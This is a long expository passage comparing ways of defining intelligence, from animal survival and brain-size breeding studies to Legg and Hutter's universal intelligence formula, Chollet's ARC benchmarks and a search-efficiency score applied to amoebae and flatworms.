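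Researchers could easily miss real benefits in studies like these. Most last only two or three years and use few animals, so they may not include a drought or a hard winter, when a good memory would matter most. Sol and colleagues add that in a social species, a few clever individuals may find food for everyone, so the benefit does not show up as a difference between them and their companions. An ability can also be vital even when every animal has it equally. If every chickadee remembered perfectly where it had hidden its food, memory would not predict which birds survived, although they would all starve without it.

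### The Scottish children of 1936

The largest body of evidence on individuals comes from humans. On 4 June 1947, nearly every schoolchild in Scotland born in 1936 took the same 45-minute intelligence test. In *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* (2017), Calvin, Batty and colleagues traced 65,765 of them until the end of 2015, by which time 25,979 had died. They reported the results as hazard ratios, where 0.75 means that at any given age, people died at three-quarters of the rate of those who had scored 15 points lower.

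| Cause of death | Hazard ratio for each extra 15 points |
|---|---|
| Respiratory disease | 0.72 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.75 |
| Stroke | 0.76 |
| Injury | 0.81 |
| Smoking-related cancers | 0.82 |
| Dementia | 0.84 |
| Cancers unrelated to smoking | 0.96 |

Growing up in a richer home seems to explain only a small part of why children who scored higher lived longer. In a representative subsample of about 5,000, allowing for the father's occupation, crowding at home and other differences in childhood weakened the links between scores and survival by only 10–26%. Smoking and adult social position mattered more in a similar Scottish sample, where they accounted for 16–58% of the links. Calvin and colleagues did not know who in the 1936 group had smoked, but the near absence of a link for cancers unrelated to smoking also suggests that cigarettes are part of the explanation. Some children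 may also have had healthier bodies from the start, which helped them both to do well on the test and to live longer.

Links of this strength matter to people, but an animal study could easily miss them. If an animal's test score predicted its death as strongly as the children's scores predicted death from heart disease, a study that recorded 20 deaths would find a significant link only about one time in four. Many of the 149 non-significant comparisons may therefore have missed a real effect. We cannot use the Scottish results to predict what happens in other species, though, because the link in people may depend partly on smoking and health information. Calvin and colleagues also did not examine whether the high scorers had more children.

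### Breeding for bigger brains

A well-fed chick may learn faster and live longer even if learning faster did not help it survive. Breeding experiments reduce this problem because the experimenters choose the parents and can raise all the offspring in the same conditions.

Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues bred guppies from parents with unusually large or small brains for their body length. Within two or three generations, the large-brained lines had brains 9–14% bigger than the small-brained lines, though their bodies were the same size. Large-brained females did better in a learning task. But as Bushwick reports in *Bigger Brains Come at a Cost*, large-brained guppies had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

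Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, put 800 guppies from these lines into each of six artificial streams. During six weeks without predators, only 57 of the 4,800 fish disappeared, and brain size made no difference. The researchers then added a pike cichlid, a fish that eats guppies, to each stream. Thirteen weeks later, 50.2% of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 43.6% of the small-brained females. Among males, the figures were 38.3% and 40.0%, which is not a significant difference. Large-brained males are more colourful, which may have made them easier for predators to spot and cancelled out any benefit of a bigger brain.

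Without predators, the small-brained fish lived longer. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept guppies from the same lines alone in tanks with plenty of food. The small-brained fish lived an average of 1,274 days and the large-brained fish 1,044, or 18% less. A bigger brain may take energy that the body would otherwise use to repair itself. This does not conflict with the result for females in the streams. About half of those females were dead by about one year old, and a fish killed by a predator at that age would not have been affected by faster ageing later in life.

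It is less certain that the large-brained females survived because they learned better. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the original experiment showed that bigger brains improve learning at all, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. A later experiment tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task that repeatedly reversed which choice earned a reward. The paper's title states the result: *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*. The large-brained females may have escaped predators by learning from close calls, or their brains may have helped in some other way, such as by processing visual information faster.

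### Breeding for better learning

Fruit flies provide a more direct test, because experimenters have bred them for learning itself. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki taught flies to avoid laying eggs on one of two kinds of food and bred from the eggs of those that remembered. Within about 20 generations, the flies had become much better learners. But their larvae competed less well for food, and in 2008 Kawecki and others reported that the adults' lives were about 15% shorter than those of ordinary flies. They also found that flies other researchers had bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young. According to Madden and colleagues, male worms bred to learn smells better also died sooner, although they fathered more offspring.

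Such costs are not always large. *What are the costs of learning?* describes an experiment in which researchers bred fast-learning parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in other insects. The fast learners lived as long as ordinary wasps and were just as fertile. But their learning advantage faded after the researchers stopped selecting for it, which suggests that fast learning had some small cost.

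In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, Dornhaus distinguishes the disadvantages of having an ability from those of using it. An animal has to build and maintain its brain whether or not it learns anything. Learning also takes time and involves mistakes. Some cactus bees of the American Southwest visit only one species of cactus and hatch already able to recognise its flowers. A young bumblebee has to learn what a flower is and how to get into it, which can take a while, but it can then use many kinds of flower. The cactus bee should do better while its cactus is common, and the bumblebee should do better if the plants change. If the plants change so quickly that past experience doesn't help, learning stops being useful.

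### Birds that live longer and mammals in danger

In 2007 Daniel Sol and others found that, among wild adult birds, species with larger brains for their body size had lower death rates. According to Kotrschal and colleagues, larger-brained mammals, birds and reptiles have also been more likely to establish themselves when people released them in new places, but larger-brained fish have not. Bird species that more often invent new ways of feeding also cope better with altered habitats, which are less likely to drive them to extinction.

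Yet a 2016 study of 474 living mammal species by Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and others found that those with larger brains for their body size were more likely to be at risk of extinction. Klotz cites this as evidence that general intelligence may harm a species even when it helps individuals. The link between brain size and extinction risk was mostly indirect, through large-brained mammals' longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Once the researchers allowed for these differences, they found no further effect of brain size across mammals as a whole, although they did find one among primates.

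A species whose adults live longer can still be at greater risk of dying out. Suppose that 10% of a large-brained species die each year and that it can replace at most 12%, while a small-brained species loses 40% but can replace 60%. The large-brained animals live much longer. If hunters then kill an extra 10% of each population every year, the large-brained species shrinks by 8% a year, even though its members are no worse than before at finding food or avoiding predators. The small-brained species can still grow by 10% a year.

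Large brains seem to have helped mammals survive an earlier wave of extinctions. Over roughly the last 100,000 years, many large mammals died out as people spread around the world and the climate changed. In 2022 Jacob Dembitzer and others compared 50 of these extinct species with 291 living ones. The survivors' brains were on average 53% larger, after adjusting for body size and taxonomic order. Dembitzer's team suggest that larger-brained animals were better at adapting their behaviour as conditions changed.

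This is harder to reconcile with the danger to large-brained mammals today, because slow breeding should have been a handicap then too. Perhaps flexible behaviour helped more against hunters with spears than it does against guns and bulldozers. The earlier extinctions may also have removed many of the species with the smallest brains for their size, leaving a different set of mammals to compare now. Researchers have not shown which explanation is right. The two studies also measured different things, since Dembitzer's team used known extinctions and Gonzalez-Voyer's team used estimates of extinction risk.

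Dornhaus points out that natural selection can spread a trait because it helps its carriers reproduce, even if it makes the whole species more likely to die out. She mentions sabre-toothed cats as a possible example. Sol and colleagues make a related distinction between relative fitness, which compares an animal with others in its population, and absolute fitness, the number of offspring it contributes to the next generation. If the best learners in a population leave 0.9 offspring each and the rest leave 0.7, selection favours learning while the population declines towards extinction.

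### The asteroid

About 66 million years ago, an asteroid struck what is now Mexico, and roughly three-quarters of all species died out, including every dinosaur except some birds. Klotz treats this and the other mass extinctions as natural experiments on whether intelligence helps a lineage survive. Studies of the asteroid extinction have linked survival to small bodies, broad diets and the ability to shelter underground or in water. Across mass extinctions, living over a wide area was the most consistent advantage for a group. Brain size is not among the traits palaeontologists have linked to surviving the asteroid extinction. Klotz considers this significant and concludes that intelligence does not reliably predict survival in a catastrophe.

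But a trait can only appear on such a list if somebody has measured it. Brains rot, so palaeontologists must work out their size and shape from the space inside the skull, and few skulls from the right time are complete enough. Much of the evidence about wide geographic range comes from clams and snails, whose brains leave no trace. We can therefore learn very little about whether brains mattered from their absence from the list.

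The list may even include some benefits of learning under another name. Dornhaus notes that animals with broad diets tend to rely more on learning, so learning could have helped some species find new food when their usual food ran out. Other survivors probably did not need it. Crocodiles, for example, can go months without eating.

Fossil birds give some evidence against Klotz's reading. In 2021 Christopher Torres, Mark Norell and Julia Clarke described a nearly complete skull of *Ichthyornis*, a toothed seabird that lived about 70 million years ago and was closely related to modern birds. Its brain was shaped more like those of earlier dinosaurs than those of modern birds, which have a much larger forebrain. Torres and his colleagues found that the first modern birds were not unusually small, so small size does not easily explain why they survived when other birds did not. They suggested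 that differences in the brain and senses may have helped modern birds survive.

Large forebrains could plausibly have helped birds survive the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, but the evidence is thin. All the surviving birds belonged to one branch of the family tree and shared many other inherited features, any of which could have saved them instead. Some researchers think it mattered more that the survivors lived on the ground, since the disaster destroyed forests around the world. Troodontids died out even though they had some of the largest brains for their size of any dinosaurs.

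The mammals fit Klotz's view better. In 2022 Ornella Bertrand and others scanned fossil skulls and found that mammals' brains became smaller relative to their bodies after the extinction, because their bodies grew faster than their brains. Their brains caught up only about ten million years later. Mammals therefore needed other things more than large brains while they took over the space the dinosaurs had left. The finding does not show whether the mammals that survived the extinction had larger or smaller brains than those that died in it.

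### What the guppies mean for a survival standard

A large-brained female guppy has better prospects than a small-brained one in a stream with a pike cichlid, but worse prospects in a safe tank. It is simpler to say that she has the same abilities in both places, and that they are more useful in the stream, than to define intelligence as the ability to survive. That definition would imply that she becomes less intelligent than the small-brained fish when the predator is removed.

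A defender of the survival standard might reply that the researchers tested the wrong abilities, and that on a farm with full feeders, it may be intelligent for a pheasant to stick with what it knows. Madden and colleagues object to calling slow reversal "poor" performance, because that assumes faster is always better. They are right that researchers should not decide in advance which speed is better, but they give no reason to think that the surviving pheasants compared several feeders and worked out that staying with one was safest. Those birds may just have been slow to change their habits on a farm where that was safer, and they might go hungry if the farmer moved the feeders every week.

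The defender could avoid this problem by averaging an animal's chances of survival over many environments. A pheasant would then get little credit for being slow to change if that helped only on one farm. But somebody would have to choose the environments, just as somebody would have to choose the umwelts over which to add up test scores.

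## Success across many environments as a formal definition

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence as success across all environments, so that a single scale would cover humans, dogs, flies, robots and chess programs. Including every environment removes the need to choose which ones to use when comparing animals.

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and looked for common features. In most of them, an individual has a goal but does not fully know its surroundings, so it has to learn. They concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an agent is anything that acts, whether an animal or a program. They thought the 52 experts' description of intelligence was compatible with theirs, since a creature that could not reason, plan or learn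 would fail in more environments. But their definition does not require any particular ability, so an agent could also succeed through abilities that no human has.

### Turning the sentence into a formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent repeatedly acts and the environment responds each time with an observation and a numerical reward from 0 to 1. This setup comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. It also resembles training a dog, which cannot follow an explanation of what its owner wants but can learn from food rewards.

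In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if she is right. With fair coins, her best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change her guess.

An agent's success in an environment is its expected total reward there. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. To combine results from infinitely many environments, they give simpler environments more weight, because infinitely many equal weights would add up to either zero or infinity.

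The complexity of an environment is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it. A row of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a long random row of zeros and ones usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The full definition is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

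Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the environment's complexity, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it. The symbol Σ means adding up the results for every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter call the total, Υ, the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler environments more weight by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, although a more complicated formula also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and then gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The principle is a guide to which explanation to believe, and it does not obviously follow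 that success in a simple environment should count for more than success in a complicated one. Legg and Hutter point out that a complicated environment need not be difficult, since it might give the full reward whatever the agent did, but this is no reason to give simple environments more weight.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores low because it can only play chess. A basic learning program that remembers which actions have worked in which situations scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. Legg and Hutter are unsure whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

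Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric". They started from definitions of human intelligence and cited IQ tests in support of Occam's razor, but the formula itself does not require human tests or a human idea of success, and humans might not score highest on it.

### A specialist against a generalist

A small example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose there are only two environments, A with a complexity of 3 bits and B with a complexity of 5. A specialist scores 1 in A and 0 in B, while a generalist scores 0.7 in A and 0.9 in B. The weights are 2^(−3) = 1/8 for A and 2^(−5) = 1/32 for B.

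| Complexities | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| A = 3 bits, B = 5 bits | 1 × 1/8 + 0 × 1/32 = 0.125 | 0.7 × 1/8 + 0.9 × 1/32 = 0.116 |
| A = 5 bits, B = 3 bits | 1 × 1/32 + 0 × 1/8 = 0.031 | 0.7 × 1/32 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.134 |

With the original complexities, the specialist wins despite failing completely in B, because A counts four times as much. If we swap the complexities, the generalist wins easily, though neither agent has changed.

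Such a swap is possible because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Chess takes many lines to describe in most programming languages, but only one word in a language with a built-in command for chess. Legg and Hutter call the chosen computer the reference machine. Switching to another machine lengthens the shortest descriptions by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. Although this hardly matters for a description millions of bits long, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so in the example a change of two bits in each complexity was enough to reverse the ranking.

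Legg and Hutter admitted that the ranking of agents could change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that without some such restriction, the ranking can change almost without limit. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as you like to the maximum. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could fully run, gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but on another it can score close to zero while other agents score close to 1.

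Doing nothing could win if most of the weight falls on an environment that gives the full reward as long as the agent does nothing, but no reward ever again once it acts. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, an agent that never acts scores at least 0.999, and one that acts immediately scores at most 0.001, however well it does in every other environment.

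Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily other machines could imitate them, and proved that his method gives no answer. If we required the machine to be easy to translate into some standard one, we would still have to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that scores on this measure are entirely subjective.

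In practice, a researcher would choose an ordinary programming language, under which nobody would expect an agent that does nothing to score highest. But people designed those languages and gave short names to the things they most often wanted to describe. A measure that avoids human tests and goals could therefore still favour environments that people find easy to describe.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also argues that the formula favours agents that do well in simple environments, although almost all environments are complex. And nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can always find the shortest description of something. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes a practical test hard to build. A simpler related test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, can be used on people. They continue sequences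 such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and the questions are graded by a version of complexity that a computer can calculate. Each question has one answer that is much simpler than any other, which makes the choice of machine matter less. However, Legg and Hutter object that the C-test measures only whether someone can spot a pattern, not whether they can act on it.

### What the formula does with survival

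Legg and Hutter mention survival as a standard only in passing. They remark that if success meant surviving or having many offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

A horseshoe crab would probably get a low score on this measure. It does well on the seabed and on the beaches where it breeds, but these are a tiny fraction of all possible environments. They are also very complex, so the formula gives them very little weight. An environment with a description 20 bits longer than another's counts about a million times less. The crab's lineage has lasted 445 million years, but this does not raise its score because the formula scores an individual agent.

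The crab's shell does not count as intelligence either. Legg and Hutter define an agent as just a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far, and having a shell is not an action the agent chooses. Their definition therefore avoids the main difficulty with defining intelligence as a lineage's propensity to persist.

Legg and Hutter's definition requires the reward to come from outside the agent. In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the reward, but it is not obvious what a wild crab's reward is. Legg and Hutter concede that human rewards and punishments, such as the pain of touching something hot, arise inside the person, and that a more accurate framework would separate goals from the environment. They include goals in the environment for simplicity. McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, asks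 whether any choice of reward must be arbitrary and proposes replacing their measure with a new one, intervention complexity.

Survival usually matters to the score because a dead agent collects no more rewards. But survival is different from intelligence, as another of Legg and Hutter's games shows. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" He gives you the note if you say yes and keeps it if you say no. After a few rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. In the thirteenth round, the man shoots anyone who says yes. Someone not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the more intelligent answer, because it was more likely to succeed given what the player knew. On this view, intelligence, like fitness, depends on expected rather than actual success.

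Someone who thinks survival is what matters could use the formula by making every environment reward only staying alive. The formula would then measure how well an agent can work out how to stay alive in worlds it has never seen. Horseshoe crabs and bacteria would probably do badly on this measure too, so even a survival standard becomes close to a problem-solving one when it includes every environment.

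Legg and Hutter's environments send abstract symbols, so to test a real crab, somebody would have to translate these into lights, smells and food that the crab can sense and cares about. If the crab then did badly, we would have to ask whether the translation was to blame, just as Macphail asked whether his animals could see the lights.

### Predicting, and gaining from it

Gamez (2025), in *P*, bases his measure on prediction, which he considers the most important component of intelligence. An agent gets credit for accurate predictions in its normal environment. Gamez uses the same kind of complexity measure as Legg and Hutter to account for the complexity of the predictions and of the environment as the agent perceives it. For an animal, this perceived environment is roughly its umwelt. A tick could get credit for expecting warm skin after smelling butyric acid, and would not be penalised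 for failing to predict the colours of the meadow.

Gamez tried the measure on a program that explored a virtual maze and on one that predicted a series of data, and showed that the calculation is feasible for simple programs. He hopes it will eventually compare humans, animals and AI systems on a single ratio scale, where one value can be twice another, as with weight. With animals, an experimenter would first have to find out what they were predicting, which is much harder to do for a crab than for a program.

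An animal may also have more than one umwelt, and the obvious way to credit it for all of them is to add up its results, which requires listing the umwelts first. A caterpillar chews leaves and the butterfly it becomes looks for flowers, so perhaps one insect has two umwelts. A crow might feed in a wood in the morning and in a car park in the afternoon, and it is unclear whether these are two umwelts or parts of one. Counting them separately may credit the crow twice for the same ability, and on a ratio scale it could look nearly twice as intelligent. We would also tend to divide our own lives most finely, because we know them best. Legg and Hutter did not need a list because they included every environment, but they had to decide how much weight to give each one.

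Intelligence requires more than prediction. A weather program may forecast a storm better than any sailor, but it doesn't use the forecast to avoid danger, as a sailor does by staying in harbour. Chen thinks that definitions based on prediction explain a great deal and are practical to test, but don't explain how predictions lead to action and benefit. His definition, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, combines the ability to predict accurately with the ability to benefit from the predictions, which he calls gainability. He divides predictions into spontaneous and reactive ones, and thinks his hypothesis can account for creativity, learning and planning. He considers it the most satisfactory definition for comparing humans with AI systems.

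Chen's proposal does fairly well on the first of the four tests he borrows from Carnap, similarity to ordinary use. A doctor who foresees a complication, a chess player who sees a threat, and a chimpanzee that avoids food its rival is about to take all predict something and gain from it. Pure mathematics fits less well. Someone who proves that there are infinitely many primes has shown intelligence, but it would be odd to say she has predicted a future event.

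A bigger problem is that "benefit" is much vaguer than predictive accuracy. We can score predictions precisely, for instance by checking whether it rains on 80% of the days when a forecaster puts the chance at 80%. But suppose two investors both predict that a share price will double. One invests $100 and the other $1 million, so the richer one gains 10,000 times as much from the same prediction, but hardly anyone would call her more intelligent for that. Similarly, a crab that can bury itself gains more from sensing a storm than one with a broken leg. To exclude advantages like money and healthy legs, Chen has to count only benefits that come from choosing well, and to say what the agent was trying to achieve. Yet he kept beliefs and desires out of the adaptation standard for the sake of exactness.

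Any definition with two parts also needs a rule for combining them. If one agent scores 0.9 for prediction and 0.2 for benefit, and another scores 0.5 for each, the first wins when we add the scores (1.1 to 1.0) and loses when we multiply them (0.18 to 0.25).

Fruitfulness is the proposal's best feature. Many neuroscientists already study the brain as an organ of prediction, and experimenters can test what a crow, a baby or a program predicts will happen next. But as Chen says, only later research can show whether a concept is fruitful, and nobody has yet established general laws about gainability. His definition is less simple than one based on prediction alone, though simplicity is the least important of the four tests. Chen has made a good case for measuring prediction, but "benefit" needs a standard of success, and he would have to choose one before comparing a person with a crab.

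### Choosing the human frame openly

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all intelligence and calls a human frame of reference "not only legitimate" but necessary.

Chollet argues that no test can cover every task. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, any two problem-solving methods do equally well when we average their results evenly over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not affect their definition, because they do not weight all environments evenly. They are right, and Chollet accepts that the problems we meet in our universe are not an even mixture. But somebody has to choose the weights, and Leike and Hutter showed how much can depend on that choice.

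Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, but even a very fit person couldn't cope on the surface of Venus. He thinks human intelligence is also general only within limits. For example, people can quickly find nearly the shortest route through a small number of points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

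Chollet also distinguishes intelligence from skill. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. In his view, developers can always produce skill at a particular task with enough practice or built-in knowledge. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

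Chollet's definition also accounts for how much the test differs from the practice. It compares the shortest program that would have been perfect in practice with the shortest one that does well enough in the test. The difficulty is the fraction of the test program that you would still have to supply if you already had the practice program. If the test program is 100 bits long and you would need another 20 bits to produce it from the practice program, the difficulty is 0.2. Because Chollet measures programs in bits, as Legg and Hutter do, his exact figures also depend on a reference machine.

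Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence treats efficiency differently from Chollet's. Wang makes limited resources part of his definition, but Legg and Hutter object that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Chollet's definition would not rank the rat higher either, because it concerns practice and built-in knowledge rather than brain size. But if a machine looked up every answer in a gigantic table prepared in advance, Legg and Hutter would call it highly intelligent as long as it succeeded in enough environments, while Chollet would give the credit to whoever prepared the table.

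### From puzzles to moves

Chollet's definition requires a test in which everyone starts with about the same knowledge. He chose the knowledge that some developmental psychologists think children are born with: ideas about objects, creatures with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. We seem to share much of this with other primates, so his approach is less narrowly human than he makes it sound. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of coloured-grid puzzles that require no language or school knowledge. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

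Developers beat the first version of ARC-AGI by using huge amounts of computing, and a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of its hidden puzzles, although people find them easy. That result is about a year old and is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do in late 2026. A percentage also leaves out efficiency, which is what Chollet most wanted to measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

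A third version, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced in March, therefore measures efficiency directly. It puts the solver in an unfamiliar game-like environment and counts the moves the solver needs to complete it. To beat the test, an AI system must solve such environments in no more moves than people need, on average.

Counting moves also works for animals, since an experimenter can count how many times a crow tries a latch before opening it. But a program that calculated for a year between two moves would score the same as one that moved at once. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the broader worry that ARC may measure skill at one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

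In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) are just as open about using a human standard, but they choose a different one. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide intelligence into ten areas, including knowledge, reasoning and memory, based on a theory of human abilities that psychologists developed from test results. They test AI systems in each area and give each system a total score from 0% to 100%. Chollet had warned against using lists of human abilities as a template for machines, because they were perhaps too human-centred and because reading, writing and other learned abilities were hard to tell apart from skills.

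Adding up scores across areas raises the same difficulty as comparing the specialist with the generalist. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth would get 90%, even if it could remember nothing from one day to the next. *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* gives overall scores of 27% for GPT-4 (2023) and 58% for GPT-5 (2025). When it penalises uneven abilities, the scores fall to 7% and 24%. Those models are now out of date, but the gap shows how much the total depends on how the scores are combined.

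Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to know when AI would match an educated person. A human standard is right for that, but it would be useless for comparing animals. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) relates their ten areas of ability to a longer list of 16 human abilities, which also includes smell, touch and bodily movement. The ten areas are meant for digital systems, so they leave these out. If they were used to assess animals, a dog would get no credit for its sense of smell and a crow would score lower because it cannot read.

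Chollet's definition is easier to adapt because it lets the user decide how much each task is worth. A biologist could value only tasks that matter to horseshoe crabs, such as finding buried worms or turning over after a wave flips them, and measure how quickly the crabs improve with practice. She could then compare them with other animals on the same shore. To compare them with people, she would have to decide how much finding worms is worth relative to solving grid puzzles, a choice Chollet says is subjective.

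## Efficient search as a measure for cells, animals and evolution

A biologist could compare each creature with chance instead of weighing buried worms against grid puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* uses people as its baseline and the number of moves as a proxy for time, computing and risk. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in a November 2025 paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, use a searcher that moves at random as the baseline. An organism scores well if it reaches a goal much more efficiently than the random searcher. The standard is still problem-solving, but it requires no comparison with humans and can be applied even to a single cell.

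The approach goes back to the 1970s, when the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described human problem-solving as search. They thought intelligence had to avert "the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". A puzzle with ten options at each of six steps has 1,111,111 positions, including the starting position. Halving the options to five leaves 19,531, about 57 times fewer. *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (2025) uses the average number of options per step to compare strategies for a puzzle whose pieces fit together into a cube.

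### The space and the score

Chis-Ciure and Levin describe a problem as a space with five parts. For a crow trying to open a latched box of food, the states are all the relevant positions of the crow and the latch, including the starting position and those in which the box is open. The operators are the crow's moves, such as pecking and pulling, each requiring some effort. The constraints rule out physically impossible moves, such as reaching through the lid. The evaluation scores how good each state is for the crow, and the horizon is how many moves ahead the crow takes into account.

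Newell and Simon built their problem spaces mainly from states and operators, and treated the rest as part of the search strategy. Chis-Ciure and Levin add the other three parts to the problem space because living things often change them. For example, an organism may gain more by loosening a constraint than by acquiring another copy of a move it already has.

The score compares two average costs of reaching the goal:

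K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_blind is the effort needed when moving at random, and τ_agent is the effort the organism needs. If moving at random takes 200 times as much effort, K is log₁₀ 200, or about 2.3. A score of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, a negative score means it does worse, and each extra point means a further tenfold reduction in effort. Scores for independent reductions add up, so if one skill cuts the effort tenfold and another cuts what remains twentyfold, their scores of 1 and about 1.3 give a total of about 2.3.

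For a fair comparison, the random searcher must have the same possible moves as the organism, and each move must use the same amount of resources for both. Chis-Ciure and Levin want to measure those resources in physical units, such as the energy a cell burns, but they use time in both of their worked examples.

### An amoeba follows a trail

*Dictyostelium discoideum* is a soil amoeba that crawls towards higher concentrations of the chemical cyclic AMP. Chis-Ciure and Levin imagine one that has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its length. When these amoebae crawl at random, they spread out at 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. A blind search takes roughly the distance squared divided by this rate, which is between 10,000/40 = 250 minutes and 10,000/30 = 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds.

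They estimate that an amoeba following the chemical takes 100 seconds, which makes it 150 to 200 times as efficient as chance and gives it a score between 2.18 and 2.30. They note that another common version of the formula halves the blind time, which would lower the score to about 1.9 to 2.0.

The 100 seconds looks too short, because it implies a speed of 60 micrometres per minute. Levine, who co-wrote one of the papers that Chis-Ciure and Levin cite for that figure, gives the speed as about one cell diameter per minute in *Eukaryotic Chemotaxis in Dictyostelium*. *A Cytohesin Homolog in Dictyostelium Amoebae* reports about 10 micrometres per minute for normal cells following cyclic AMP. At that speed the trip takes ten minutes, the saving falls to between 25-fold and 33-fold, and the score is about 1.4 to 1.5, so the amoeba still does much better than chance.

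The same study included mutant amoebae that steered about as well as normal ones but crawled at only 8 micrometres per minute. Their slower crawling would raise their score by about 0.1 compared with normal cells, if they turned as often. The rate at which randomly crawling cells spread is proportional to the square of their speed, so the mutants would spread 64% as fast. A blind search would therefore take them 1.56 times as long, while a directed trip would take only 1.25 times as long.

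### A flatworm in barium

The other model concerns *Dugesia japonica*, a freshwater flatworm that can regrow its head. In 2019 Maya Emmons-Bell, Levin and others reported keeping these worms in barium chloride, which blocks the channels that carry potassium in and out of cells. About 83% lost their heads within 72 hours. A bud of new tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had normal-looking heads that tolerated barium. Worms that then spent 30 days in fresh water lost this tolerance, and a second exposure destroyed their heads within a day. The tolerance was therefore not a permanent genetic change.

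About 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known coding sequences (called genes here for simplicity) had become either more or less active in the new heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that a worm has to change the right ten of these genes to tolerate barium. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. They assume that 100,000 stem cells each try one combination per 30-hour division cycle, so a blind search through every combination would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The worm took 37 days, or about 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds. The blind search would therefore take roughly 10²¹ times as long, which gives the worm a score of about 21.

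They call this estimate conservative because it ignores the genes that did not change and lets the blind search use every stem cell at once. But they also assume that only one combination of ten will work, which makes the worm's search look more efficient. The experiments do not show this. Drugs that block calcium or chloride channels prevent the original damage, which suggests that a much smaller change might be enough.

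There may also be far fewer genes to choose from. *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* (Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin, 2026) reports only 132 genes whose expression differed between worms that had regrown their heads in barium and untreated worms. Of these, 42 also changed in worms that had regrown from tail pieces without barium. The 2019 study had not separated the effects of barium from those of growing a new head. But the newer study examined whole worms, which may hide changes confined to the head, so it does not simply correct the earlier one.

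The table shows what happens to the score when these assumptions change and the rest of the model stays the same.

| Genes that must change | Genes to choose from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,700 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 2,700 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2,700 | 21 |
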